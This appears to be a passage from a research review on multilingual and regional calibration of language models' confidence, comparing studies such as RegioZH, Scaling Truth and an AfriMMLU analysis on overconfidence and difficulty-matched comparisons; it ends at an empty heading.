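On the exam questions, every model family's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones outside English, with average AUROCs lower by 0.06 to 0.16. Seven of the eight families were also worse calibrated. Llama 3 had the largest gap in expected calibration error (ECE), with 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the other languages. The ECE gap was only 0.016 for Qwen3, whose training data covers 119 languages, compared with 0.055 for Qwen2.5, whose data covers 29. More training text in other languages may explain the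 improvement, but Qwen3 also differs from Qwen2.5 in other ways.

A good ECE can be misleading. Llama 3's ECE was 0.082 in Yorùbá, much better than its 0.182 in Spanish, but it got only 27.4% of the Yorùbá questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It was well calibrated because its confidence was also low, and an AUROC of 0.58 shows that its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

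These tests ask the same questions in each language, but a question may still be harder to answer in a language the model handles less well. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tried to allow for this by comparing a statistical model that includes accuracy with one that doesn't. Higher accuracy went with lower calibration error, but language still predicted calibration error with accuracy included. Harder questions therefore don't seem to explain all of the difference in calibration between languages.

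The Llama 3 results also suggest where some of the language problem arises inside a model. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and testers normally read token probabilities from the last one. *Beyond the Final Layer* applied the same output step to earlier layers and recorded how much probability each gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In many other languages, it was best earlier, from about layer 24 of Llama 3's 32, and then got worse.

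Reading confidence from the best single layer reduced Llama 3's average ECE from 0.224 to 0.143 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71. The higher AUROC suggests the last layers had lost useful information. For Aya, a model built for many languages, using the earlier layer improved calibration but slightly worsened ranking. The researchers suggest training mostly on English adapts the last layers to English at the expense of other languages.

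Every language version had the same questions, so these results don't directly show whether the place matters, and neither do those from Grimbly's translated exam questions. But they suggest a test using English questions about Maharashtra. If models are poorly calibrated about Maharashtra for the same reason, an earlier layer should give better confidence estimates than the last on these questions. If the last layer is still the best, as it was for other English questions, there must be another cause.

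### A study that varied both

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, measured models' confidence while varying both the language of the questions and the place they were about, though the models they tested are now old. They had GPT-4 write questions about the society, culture and geography of France, China, Japan, Thailand, and Britain and the United States as one group. After checking the translations, they kept 857 questions and asked each one in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They also tested the models on translated sets of general trivia, science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

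On the general questions, the language affected calibration more than ranking. Averaged over the question sets and three confidence methods, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.230 in English and 0.411 in Thai, while its AUROC was about 0.68 in both. Xue and colleagues describe English as the best calibrated language, but Llama 3.1 was about equally well calibrated in French, with an ECE of 0.226 in French and 0.228 in English.

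On the country questions, Llama 3.1 tended to do best in the language of the country. The researchers therefore had the model identify the right language for each question and answer in it:

| | Always in English | In the language of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| ECE | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| AUROC | 0.731 | 0.773 |

The local language was slightly better on all three measures. If the same were true of Marathi, asking the local questions in English would not have helped Kale's models. But French, Chinese and Japanese have far more text online than Marathi. The Nigerian study found the opposite for Yorùbá. Nigerian questions in Yorùbá got the fewest right answers of any combination. In Almeida and colleagues' news questions, the local language usually made little difference.

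Xue and colleagues' test is less useful for judging the effect of place. It covers no country as thinly documented as Chad. GPT-4 wrote the questions from its own knowledge, which favours facts that other models are likely to have learned. Nothing ensured that the questions about Thailand were as hard as those about Britain.

### The comparison that would decide it

A decisive test would ask the same current models about Maharashtra and about a well-documented place, such as Ohio, in both English and Marathi. All the questions would come from the same kind of local news report, and people would grade all the answers by the same rules. The tester would then compare results on equally hard questions, judging difficulty by how often other models get them right.

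If the models were more overconfident only when asked in Marathi, and this held for both places, the language would be the cause. If they were equally overconfident about both places when asked equally hard questions in English, Kale's gap would most likely come from obscure questions, unnatural translations or both. A set of 201 questions is too small to show this reliably. With about 400 questions for each place, a study would detect a real difference of ten percentage points in overconfidence about four times in five.

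The English questions would be the most informative because they remove the effect of language. If a model answers the same share of questions correctly about Solapur as about Toledo, Ohio, but is clearly more confident about Solapur, then the place itself makes the model worse at judging what it knows.

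## Whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does

A model becomes more overconfident about a region only if its average confidence falls by less than its accuracy. The compounding view predicts this, while the tracking view predicts that the two fall together. Calibration error alone, such as the high ECE that Kale found on local Marathi questions, doesn't show how far confidence and accuracy each fell.

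### Sentiment and emotion in Indonesian languages

The clearest case of confidence falling along with accuracy comes from Indonesia. Fadli and colleagues had the classifier Jev label the sentiment or emotion of the same sentences in Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese, Acehnese and Buginese. They expected that calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, would be higher in the regional languages, because earlier multilingual models had been worse calibrated in languages with little data. An audit of this kind of classifier had also found three times as much calibration error in Russian as in English.

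The table shows how Jev's results in the regional languages differed from its results in Indonesian. Positive numbers mean it did worse in the regional languages.

| Task | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy | Average error along the risk–coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 10 languages | −0.036 | −0.040 | +0.058 |
| Sentiment, 7 languages | −0.020 | −0.023 | +0.039 |
| Emotion, 7 languages | +0.010 | +0.017 | +0.090 |

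On both sentiment tasks, the ECE was lower in the regional languages, by more than chance would explain. In the set of ten languages, Jev's confidence fell by four percentage points more than its accuracy did, so it was less overconfident in those languages than in Indonesian. On the emotion task, confidence fell slightly less than accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance.

The last column seems to contradict the others. Fadli and colleagues conclude from it that Jev's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the regional languages. Both results can hold at once, since good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking. Suppose a classifier labels 100 sentences in each of two languages:

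| | Indonesian | Regional language |
|---|---|---|
| More confident answers | 80 at 95%, of which 76 right | 50 at 80%, of which 40 right |
| Less confident answers | 20 at 50%, of which 10 right | 50 at 60%, of which 30 right |
| Accuracy | 86% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 86% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated in both languages, but its confidence scores are more useful for finding errors in Indonesian. Discarding the 20 least confident answers removes 10 of the 14 errors in Indonesian, but only about 8 of 30 in the regional language, where the errors are spread through answers that all have middling confidence.

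Fadli and colleagues' evidence is stronger for calibration than for ranking, because lower accuracy alone raises the average error along the curve. The calibration figures are also limited because they combine all the regional languages. Jev's accuracy rose by 37 points when it read a human translation into Indonesian instead of the Buginese sentence, but translation hardly helped in some other languages. Jev could be overconfident in Buginese and underconfident in a language closer to Indonesian without much change in the average.

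The result may not extend to chatbots either. Jev's maker sells it as a calibrated classifier, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose language model, was systematically overconfident on the same sentences.

Confidence also tracks accuracy more easily when a model is labelling a sentence than when it is recalling a fact. With three possible labels, a classifier that can't interpret the sentence at all can still give each label a probability of 33%, and it will be right about a third of the time. A model whose training data never mentioned who runs a Chadian town has no such short list. It may put most of its probability on one plausible name, which is almost certain to be wrong.

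### Chinese in five places

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese and found far more overconfidence. Native speakers from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia wrote 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions. In Singapore and Malaysia, for example, a phrase that literally means "kick a ball" can refer to the malt drink Milo. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy ranged from 60.9% for Taiwan to 31.5% for Singapore. The Singapore questions were not unusually hard for people, who got 79.5% of them right, close to their scores for the other places.

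The researchers also measured the confidence of three open models. A question could have more than one correct option, so they calculated the probability of a model producing each possible combination, such as "a" or "a and c", and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. The model's confidence was the rescaled probability of its most likely combination.

They then softened the probabilities with a setting called *temperature*. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results, so that 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The order stays the same, and so does accuracy. These are the ECEs:

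| | GLM-4 | GLM-4, softened | Qwen3 | SeaLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Mainland China | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Malaysia | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Taiwan | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Hong Kong | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Lowering GLM-4's confidence reduced its ECE everywhere, so most of the error must have been overconfidence. Singapore had the highest ECE for all three models. Even with its confidence lowered, GLM-4 had a higher ECE for Singapore than it originally had for Taiwan.

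Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models often detect a local expression but give it the wrong meaning. One Singapore and Malaysia question used a word that means "working" there and "workmanship" in mainland China. GLM-4 first read it correctly, as a remark about someone's wages, but then accepted a reply about handicrafts. This resembles the errors models make about well-known names and fits the compounding view.

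The gap between Qwen3's confidence and its accuracy on the Singapore questions depends heavily on how the researchers scored the answers. By their method, Qwen3 got 6.4% of the questions right with an average confidence of 79%. When they simply asked it the questions, it got 36.5% right. Choosing a combination at random would be right 6.6% of the time across the whole test, so the scoring method made Qwen3 look as if it knew nothing. With 36.5% accuracy, the same confidence would be about 42 points too high instead of 73, which is still severe overconfidence.

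Data coverage also doesn't easily explain the order of the places. All three models had a higher ECE for mainland China than for Malaysia, although far more Chinese text comes from the mainland. All three had their lowest ECE for Hong Kong, whose questions draw heavily on Cantonese. When GLM-4 answered normally, it got 39.8% right for both Hong Kong and Singapore, but its ECE was three times as high for Singapore. Accuracy may have differed more under the researchers' scoring method, so the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard for the model.

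Singapore is also one of the richest countries in the world, and there is plenty of English text about it. Its local Chinese may be scarce online, but a model that misunderstands Singaporean slang could still know a lot about Singapore. The study tests whether models understand a regional variety of Chinese, so it can support the compounding view only by analogy.

### Fact-checked claims from the North and the South

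Only one of the three studies, *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), tests knowledge of events and public affairs. It tested nine models on 5,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. The claims came from 174 organisations and were in 47 languages. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview, and all are now old.

The researchers measured confidence by the *certainty rate*, the share of claims on which a model gave a definite verdict of true or false, rather than by asking for percentages. An answer such as "probably true" did not count as definite. *Selective accuracy* was the share of definite verdicts that were right.

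Small models gave verdicts on many claims but were often wrong. Llama 2 7B gave a verdict on up to 88% of claims, depending on the prompt, and was correct about 60% of the time. GPT-4o's verdicts were up to 89% correct, but it gave one on fewer than half of the claims. Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability.

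For the regional comparison, two annotators sorted the claims by the place they concerned. The researchers then drew 1,000 claims about the Global North and 1,000 about the Global South, each set balanced between true and false. They did break confidence down by region, and it fell for almost every model:

| Model | Definite verdicts, North | Definite verdicts, South |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 22% |
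| GPT-4 | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 27% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80% | 60% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 98% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different declines for a few models, such as about 12% for the two smaller Llamas, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But every decline except Mistral 7B's was far larger than chance would produce, so the direction is clear.

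Selective accuracy also fell, by 6% to 12% for the three Llama models, Mixtral and o1-preview. It fell by 3.9% for GPT-4o, which could be chance. The number of wrong verdicts a user sees depends on both selective accuracy and how often the model gives a verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 gave fewer wrong verdicts on claims about the South than on claims about the North because they gave far fewer verdicts on the South. The two smallest Llama models gave more wrong verdicts on the South. They also gave fewer verdicts there, but the reduction was too small to offset their lower accuracy.

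Even those Llama models did not have a higher hallucination rate for the South, where the rate is the share of claims a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong verdict. Llama 2 7B withheld a verdict on 42 of the northern claims and 128 of the southern ones, about three times as many. Its wrong verdicts would also have had to triple for the rate to stay level, but about 40% of its verdicts were wrong, so tripling them would take more than the 1,000 claims in the set. Its hallucination rate was therefore lower for the South. The same calculation gives a lower rate for every model whose certainty fell, which favours the tracking view.

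Withholding a verdict is only a rough sign of self-knowledge, however, because the models also withheld one when a claim referred to a photograph or video they couldn't see. If fact-checkers in the South deal with more claims of this kind, the models would look more cautious there even if they didn't recognise any gap in their knowledge.

Language may also explain some of the drop. With prompts in the language of the claim, GPT-4 gave a verdict on 48% of English claims, 27% of Portuguese and 19% of Hindi. The regional figures seem to come from a different prompt, written in English, but the claims stayed in their original languages. That prompt also told the models to answer "True" or "False" only when "absolutely certain", which an ordinary user would rarely do. Models might distinguish less between North and South without that instruction.

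The differences between models were larger than the differences between regions. On claims about the South, Llama 2 7B gave a verdict almost four times as often as GPT-4o, and its verdicts were much less reliable. At late 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost less than $0.10 with Llama 2 7B, $2.22 with GPT-4o and $88.75 with o1-preview. Qazi and colleagues worry that organisations with little money will use the cheapest models. People in poorer countries could then see more overconfident answers because of the model they can afford, even if no single model is more overconfident about their country.

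### When stated confidence hardly moves

Confidence that models state as a percentage seems to respond less to missing knowledge than Jev's confidence, which is a probability, or a certainty rate, which counts verdicts. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which tests models on short factual questions about Korea, reports that they often stated a confidence near 100% even when they were wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.615 for HCX SEED 14B, a model specialised in Korean, and 0.714 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

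A model that reports about 100% confidence on every question would look more overconfident about a thinly documented country, but it would be just as overconfident on equally hard questions about France. *KoSimpleQA* doesn't include questions about other countries for comparison, and South Korea is rich and well documented.

The certainty of a model's wording can also fall less than its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined answers to translated exam questions, focusing on those worded with strong certainty. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The share was higher in every other language tested, including Mandarin, where it was 18%. These shares would have been equal if GPT-4o had reserved strong wording for equally reliable answers in every language. The gap is moderate, and scarce data alone does not explain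 it, since Mandarin is one of the best documented languages.

### How instruction tuning can raise confidence

*Instruction tuning* could cause confidence to fall less than accuracy. In this part of post-training, developers train a model on example requests and good answers to them, mostly in a few widely used languages. The model could learn from these examples to answer confidently, and carry that habit over to subjects and languages about which they taught it nothing new.

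Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested this by tuning three small open models themselves. They measured token probabilities before and after on the same exam questions, in 29 languages on one test and 42 on another. They also tried *label smoothing*, which trains the model towards slightly less than 100% probability for the right answer and spreads the remainder over the alternatives. These are the averages over the 42 languages for one of the tuning datasets:

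| | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before tuning | 32.6% | 35.4% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy after | 37.2% | 37.2% | 43.9% |
| ECE before tuning | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| ECE after | 0.317 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| ECE after, with label smoothing | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

After tuning, Llama's accuracy rose by less than one point, while its expected calibration error (ECE) tripled. Gemma's accuracy rose by nearly five points, but its ECE rose sixfold. In Yorùbá, which was not in the tuning data, accuracy did not change but confidence rose.

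Training on the same examples with smoothed, slightly softer targets produced almost the same accuracy and much less calibration error. The overconfidence therefore came largely from training the model towards complete certainty rather than from the content of the examples.

Such a habit could widen the difference in overconfidence between regions even if it raised confidence equally everywhere. Suppose tuning raises confidence by 15 points on every answer, but raises accuracy by 10 points on well-documented countries and not at all on others. Overconfidence would then grow by 5 points for the well-documented countries and by 15 for the rest.

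Huang and colleagues did not test this for places, since all their questions were translations of the same English exams. Their averages also don't show whether ECE rose more in languages with little data. The effect was not universal either, since tuning on the same data slightly improved Mistral's calibration on the test in 29 languages, lowering its ECE from 0.150 to 0.132.

The effect of instruction tuning also depends on how confidence is measured. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared tuned and untuned models in seven languages, including Hindi and Japanese. Tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities and self-consistency, as Huang and colleagues would predict, but it made both better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It consistently improved the calibration of confidence that the models stated in words or numbers, but stated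 percentages were still the worst calibrated signal. Instruction tuning is therefore a plausible reason why token probabilities fall less than accuracy does, but it doesn't explain why chatbots' stated confidence is so high.

### Measuring the lag

Studies have yet to measure how far one model's confidence and accuracy each fall between well-documented and thinly documented countries on the same kind of factual question, such as questions about official statistics. To measure this, a tester would ask every question in English, require an answer and a percentage for confidence each time, and also record token probabilities where the developer releases them.

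Grouping countries by data coverage would be better than plotting each one separately. With only a few dozen questions per country, chance alone would make measured accuracy vary between countries. Confidence would not follow that chance variation, so it would seem to change less than accuracy even in a model whose confidence perfectly tracked its true accuracy.

If confidence falls about as much as accuracy from the best documented group to the least, the tracking view is right about average overconfidence. If confidence falls clearly less, the tracking view is wrong, but the compounding view holds only if the lag remains on equally hard questions. Grimbly makes this comparison for African languages.

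## Whether the gap remains when questions are equally hard

Harder questions can make a model look more overconfident, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that an easy test can make self-knowledge look better than it is. Grimbly's November 2026 study of African languages seems to be the first to adjust for difficulty when comparing how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones in different languages. Its questions are translated, so it tests language and not place, but anyone comparing questions about Chad with questions about France also has to account for difficulty and could use similar methods.

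### The gap on all questions

The main test, AfriMMLU, consists of 500 four-option exam questions in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. The subjects include geography, elementary mathematics and facts about the world. Grimbly also used AfriXNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and three tests of science, reading and general exam knowledge. Models can favour a particular answer letter, so Grimbly asked each question several times with the options in different positions.

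Seven open models supply most of the results. Three others, which their developers had adapted for African languages, did no better than chance even in English, so Grimbly left them out. These are the AfriMMLU results, with confidence read from token probabilities. In each cell, the English figure comes first and the average for the African languages second:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
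| Aya Expanse 8B | 55% / 31% | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0.728 / 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% / 33% | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.792 / 0.604 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% / 38% | 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.836 / 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% / 34% | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.818 / 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82% / 39% | 0.15 / 0.48 | 0.895 / 0.631 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69% / 33% | 0.24 / 0.47 | 0.766 / 0.579 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% / 40% | 0.14 / 0.30 | 0.878 / 0.631 |

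Across the seven models, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Confidence also fell less than accuracy. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE. By that estimate, average confidence fell by 15 points, from about 93% in English to 78% in the African languages, while accuracy fell by about 34. Qwen2.5 32B's confidence fell by 10 points and its accuracy by 43, but Llama 3.1's confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy, by 26 points compared with 28.

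### Two ways to adjust for difficulty

To adjust for difficulty, Grimbly first scored how hard each English question was. AfriMMLU's questions come from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test in English, and public records show how 5,226 other open models answered them. The more of those models missed a question, the higher its difficulty score. Grimbly also calculated a second score from the errors of the other models in the study.

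There are two ways to use such a score, and they can give different answers. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in Swahili. By the English score, half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on easy questions | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right answers on hard questions | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| AUROC, easy questions | 0.80 | 0.60 |
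| AUROC, hard questions | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, all questions | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A tester could check whether the model's confidence is less useful in Swahili by comparing Swahili questions with English questions the model misses just as often. The model gets 30% of all the Swahili questions right and 30% of the hard English ones. On these two sets, the AUROC is 0.60 for Swahili and 0.55 for English, so the gap disappears.

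Alternatively, the tester could compare easy questions with easy ones and hard questions with hard ones, then average the results. This gives 0.675 for English and 0.575 for Swahili, so half of the original gap of 0.20 remains. This comparison shows whether the model's confidence is less useful in Swahili than in English for questions of the same English difficulty.

### What happened to the gap

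The real data behaved much like the example:

| AfriMMLU questions compared | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| Only the hardest English questions, until accuracy matches | +0.015 |
| All English questions, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 |
| Questions of equal English difficulty | −0.116 to −0.196 |

Both ways of matching accuracy brought the difference between English and African-language questions close to zero, and what remained could easily be due to chance. Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness on hard English questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth, compared with 0.60 across all the African-language questions.

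To compare questions of equal English difficulty, Grimbly sorted them into ten bands. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the difficulty score used and the weight given to each band. Closing the gap would require removing about a third of the questions, even starting with those whose removal shrinks it most, so the result doesn't depend on a few odd questions.

Lower accuracy in the African languages does not by itself lower the AUROC. Grimbly checked this by discarding right English answers at random until English accuracy fell to the African level, and the gap stayed at 0.223. AUROC compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones, and discarding right answers at random barely changes their spread of confidence. The gap therefore closes in the accuracy-matched comparison because of the kind of English questions that remain.

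### Why the cause is still unclear

The accuracy-matched result supports the difficulty view less strongly than it first appears to. Confidence ranked answers about equally well once the models were wrong equally often, but the English questions in that comparison were included because models tend to get them wrong, and many are probably traps with a wrong option that looks right. In a version with ten models, which scored difficulty for each model by the other models' errors, English accuracy on the hardest tenth of questions was 16%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The AUROC there was 0.37, so the models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

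A Swahili question may instead be hard because the model can't read it properly. A model can therefore be wrong equally often on two sets of questions for unrelated reasons. Even if its confidence ranks answers equally poorly on both sets, that doesn't show that its confidence works the same way in both languages. When Grimbly limited the African languages to the same hard questions as English, English kept a small lead of 0.046.

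The comparison at equal English difficulty has the opposite weakness. It seems to show that confidence itself is weaker in African languages, but the questions were still harder for the models in those languages. Accuracy in African languages was 46 to 56 percentage points lower than in English in the four easiest bands, and about the same only in the hardest band. A question's difficulty in English is also only weakly related to its difficulty in an African language, as the correlation between the two accuracies across questions was 0.35.

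The bands with the largest differences in accuracy also had the largest differences in AUROC. Across models and bands, the correlation was 0.86, and on the fitted line the AUROC difference is near zero where accuracy is equal. We would expect this pattern if question difficulty explained the gap. However, where accuracy was similar in both languages, it was also close to chance, so confidence could hardly have distinguished right answers from wrong ones in either. A clear test would need questions that a model usually gets right, and equally often, in both languages. AfriMMLU has hardly any, and Grimbly concludes that the data can't show whether the gap comes from weaker confidence or harder questions.

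Belebele, the reading test, allows a fairer comparison because some models answered more than half of its African-language questions correctly. For those models, after Grimbly matched accuracy, AUROC was 0.11 higher in the African languages than in English. But the English questions were again chosen because models miss them, so this is weak evidence that confidence separates right from wrong answers better in the African languages.

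Harder questions don't always make a model's confidence a worse guide to which of its answers are right. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions in English and had them state their confidence. Of six subject groups, applied and professional subjects had the lowest average accuracy, 82.8%, but the highest AUROC, 0.750. The humanities had the highest accuracy, 92.2%, and an AUROC of 0.688. Accuracy varied much less between these subjects than between English and African languages, so the result doesn't rule out the difficulty view. But it means testers can't assume that a given loss of accuracy will lower AUROC by a predictable amount.

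### Calibration changes direction

On all AfriMMLU questions, the ECE of token probabilities was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, but it was 0.09 lower when the comparison included only the hardest English questions. The models were worse calibrated on those English questions than on African-language questions they missed equally often, because they answered many of the English ones confidently and wrongly. Self-consistency gave the same result for all eight models on which Grimbly tested it.

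This counts against the view that using an African language adds to a model's overconfidence, because the extra overconfidence should have remained after questions were matched for difficulty. The trap questions weaken this evidence, since they make calibration in English look unusually bad.

Verbalised confidence, the percentage a model states, behaved differently. In the African languages it had an ECE of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probability, while in English both had an ECE of 0.231. After Grimbly matched accuracy, verbalised confidence was still slightly worse calibrated in the African languages, by 0.03. Harder questions therefore don't seem to explain the whole difference for this signal, the only one an ordinary user is likely to see.

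In the African languages, asking for a percentage added 0.286 to the error for Llama 3.1 and almost nothing for Qwen2.5 32B. It also added little on AfriXNLI. Some of the extra error could have arisen because the percentage prompt led models to choose different answers, but an extra error of 0.105 remained on AfriMMLU questions where both prompts produced the same answer.

### Larger models and translated questions

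Larger models had wider gaps. The AUROC gap between English and the African languages grew from 0.243 in Qwen2.5 7B to 0.264 in Qwen2.5 32B, and from 0.187 in Qwen3 8B to 0.247 in Qwen3 32B. Confidence became more useful in the African languages, but it improved more in English. Accuracy also improved more in English, rising from 55% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) to 82% in the largest, while in the African languages it rose from 30% to 39%.

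Across all models and languages, AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly the same curve, by about 0.06 for every ten points of accuracy. This may explain why the gap was wider for larger models, since their accuracy rose much more in English than in the other language. The shared curve doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both languages when questions are equally hard, because its points come from different models and questions.

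Grimbly machine-translated the African-language questions into English for the eight models smaller than 32B, to see how much of the problem came from reading the question. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points and AUROC by 0.06. Among questions equally hard in English, translation narrowed the gap from 0.18 to 0.14, or by about a quarter. Mistakes by the translator, a fairly small model, may explain part of the remaining gap.

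The elementary mathematics results support the same conclusion. The answer options are mostly numbers, so a model has less to read in the African language, and the unadjusted gap was about half as large as on the whole test. Neither result is much evidence about a question on Chad asked in English, because the model can read that question but lacks the fact needed to answer it.

### How many questions a model could safely answer

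Grimbly's answered share is the share of questions a model answers itself when an operator passes its least confident answers to a person to keep the error rate on the rest within a limit. The share is lower when the model's confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The limit is each model's own error rate in English, which averaged 31% across the seven models.

A model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%) without exceeding its English error rate. The share would have been 50.8% if the model had given the same answers but with higher confidence in every correct one than in any wrong one.

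A simple calculation gives nearly the same upper limit. If a model gets 35 of 100 African-language questions right, a perfect ranking puts those 35 answers first. The operator can then let through another 16 answers, all wrong, for a total of 51 before the error rate passes 31%. Low accuracy alone therefore reduces the share of answers let through from 100% to about 51%, and poor ranking reduces it further to about 8%.

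The share was highest for Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% for most of the other languages. It was more closely related to accuracy in a language than to the amount of digital resources in that language. Stronger models didn't necessarily have higher shares. Gemma 2 9B could answer 13% of the questions and Qwen2.5 32B only 7%, although Qwen was slightly more accurate in the African languages. Qwen also made fewer mistakes in English, so it had to meet a stricter limit.

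Grimbly ordered the African-language answers by the model's confidence on the English version of each question, but this lowered the share to 0.2%. Whether a model can answer a question in English apparently does little to predict whether it can answer the same question in Hausa.

These shares are somewhat optimistic because Grimbly chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. A real operator would have to choose it beforehand and might exceed the error limit. The shares also come from multiple-choice questions and may not apply to open-ended ones.

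### Why recalibration does not raise the share

*Recalibration* corrects a model's confidence scores after it has produced them. Grimbly used a standard method that learns from half of the questions how often answers at each confidence level are right, then adjusts the scores on the other half. This reduced the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, close to perfect. The answered share in that second half stayed at 7.5%.

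Five answers are enough to show why. They appear here from most to least confident:

| Answer | Original confidence | Recalibrated confidence | Result | Error rate if the model answers this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | Right | 0% |
| B | 90% | 50% | Wrong | 50% |
| C | 85% | 40% | Right | 33% |
| D | 80% | 30% | Wrong | 50% |
| E | 75% | 20% | Wrong | 60% |

Two of the five answers are right, so accuracy is 40%. The original confidence averages 85%, which is far too high, and the recalibrated confidence averages exactly 40%. With an error limit of 31%, however, the model can give only answer A in either case. The operator would set the threshold between 90% and 95% before recalibration and between 50% and 60% afterwards.

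C has to move above B for the model to give two answers. Recalibration can't do this, because it gives every answer with 90% confidence the same new score and always keeps that score above the new score for answers with 85% confidence. It doesn't use information about which particular answers are wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove that any correction that preserves the order of the scores lets through the same answers. In their tests on image recognition, temperature scaling, a common correction, greatly improved calibration but barely improved the choice of which answers to accept. It can reorder answers slightly when there are more than two options, because it rescales the probabilities of all the options together. Corrections that round scores into a few groups can make the choice worse, because answers in the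 same group then tie. Larger gains require new information about individual answers, such as whether several models agree.

Recalibration still makes the percentages useful to readers, because answers given 40% confidence are then right about 40% of the time. In Grimbly's data, it cut the ECE of verbalised confidence in the African languages to 0.04, but the AUROC stayed near chance, so a user would have known that the model was often wrong, but not which answers to check.

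### Other ways to control for accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in accuracy distort comparisons of calibration between models, as they do between easy and hard questions. If two overconfident models express the same confidence, the more accurate one looks better calibrated.

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to correct for differences in accuracy when comparing two models' ECE. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another weights right and wrong answers so that both models have the same accuracy. The third has both models judge the same set of answers. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one correction changed which model had the better ECE. That figure is higher because any of the three corrections could change the result, but when two models differ in accuracy, a raw difference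 in ECE is still weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

Reweighting right and wrong answers adjusts ECE for performance but doesn't change AUROC, for the same reason that discarding right answers at random left Grimbly's gap unchanged. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ described in *Metacognition in LLMs* adjusts for performance, but it requires a task with two possible responses, so it doesn't suit open questions.

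Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, therefore used a different measure, the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes:

share = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The share is 0 if the confidence gives no information about whether the answer is right and 1 if it is always enough to determine this.

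On English trivia, the base version of Llama 3 8B got 47.8% of the questions right and had a share of 0.300. Gemma 2 9B got 62.7% right but had a share of only 0.151. One model can therefore know more than another but give less useful warnings. The measure adjusts for the number of right answers but not for how hard the questions are, so comparing regions would require combining it with Grimbly's approach.

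An earlier version of this study reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that finding after discovering that the automatic grader had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because the right answer was inside a longer sentence. Uneven grading could also create a false difference between countries, for example if a grader accepted fewer spellings of Chadian names.

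### Newer and commercial models

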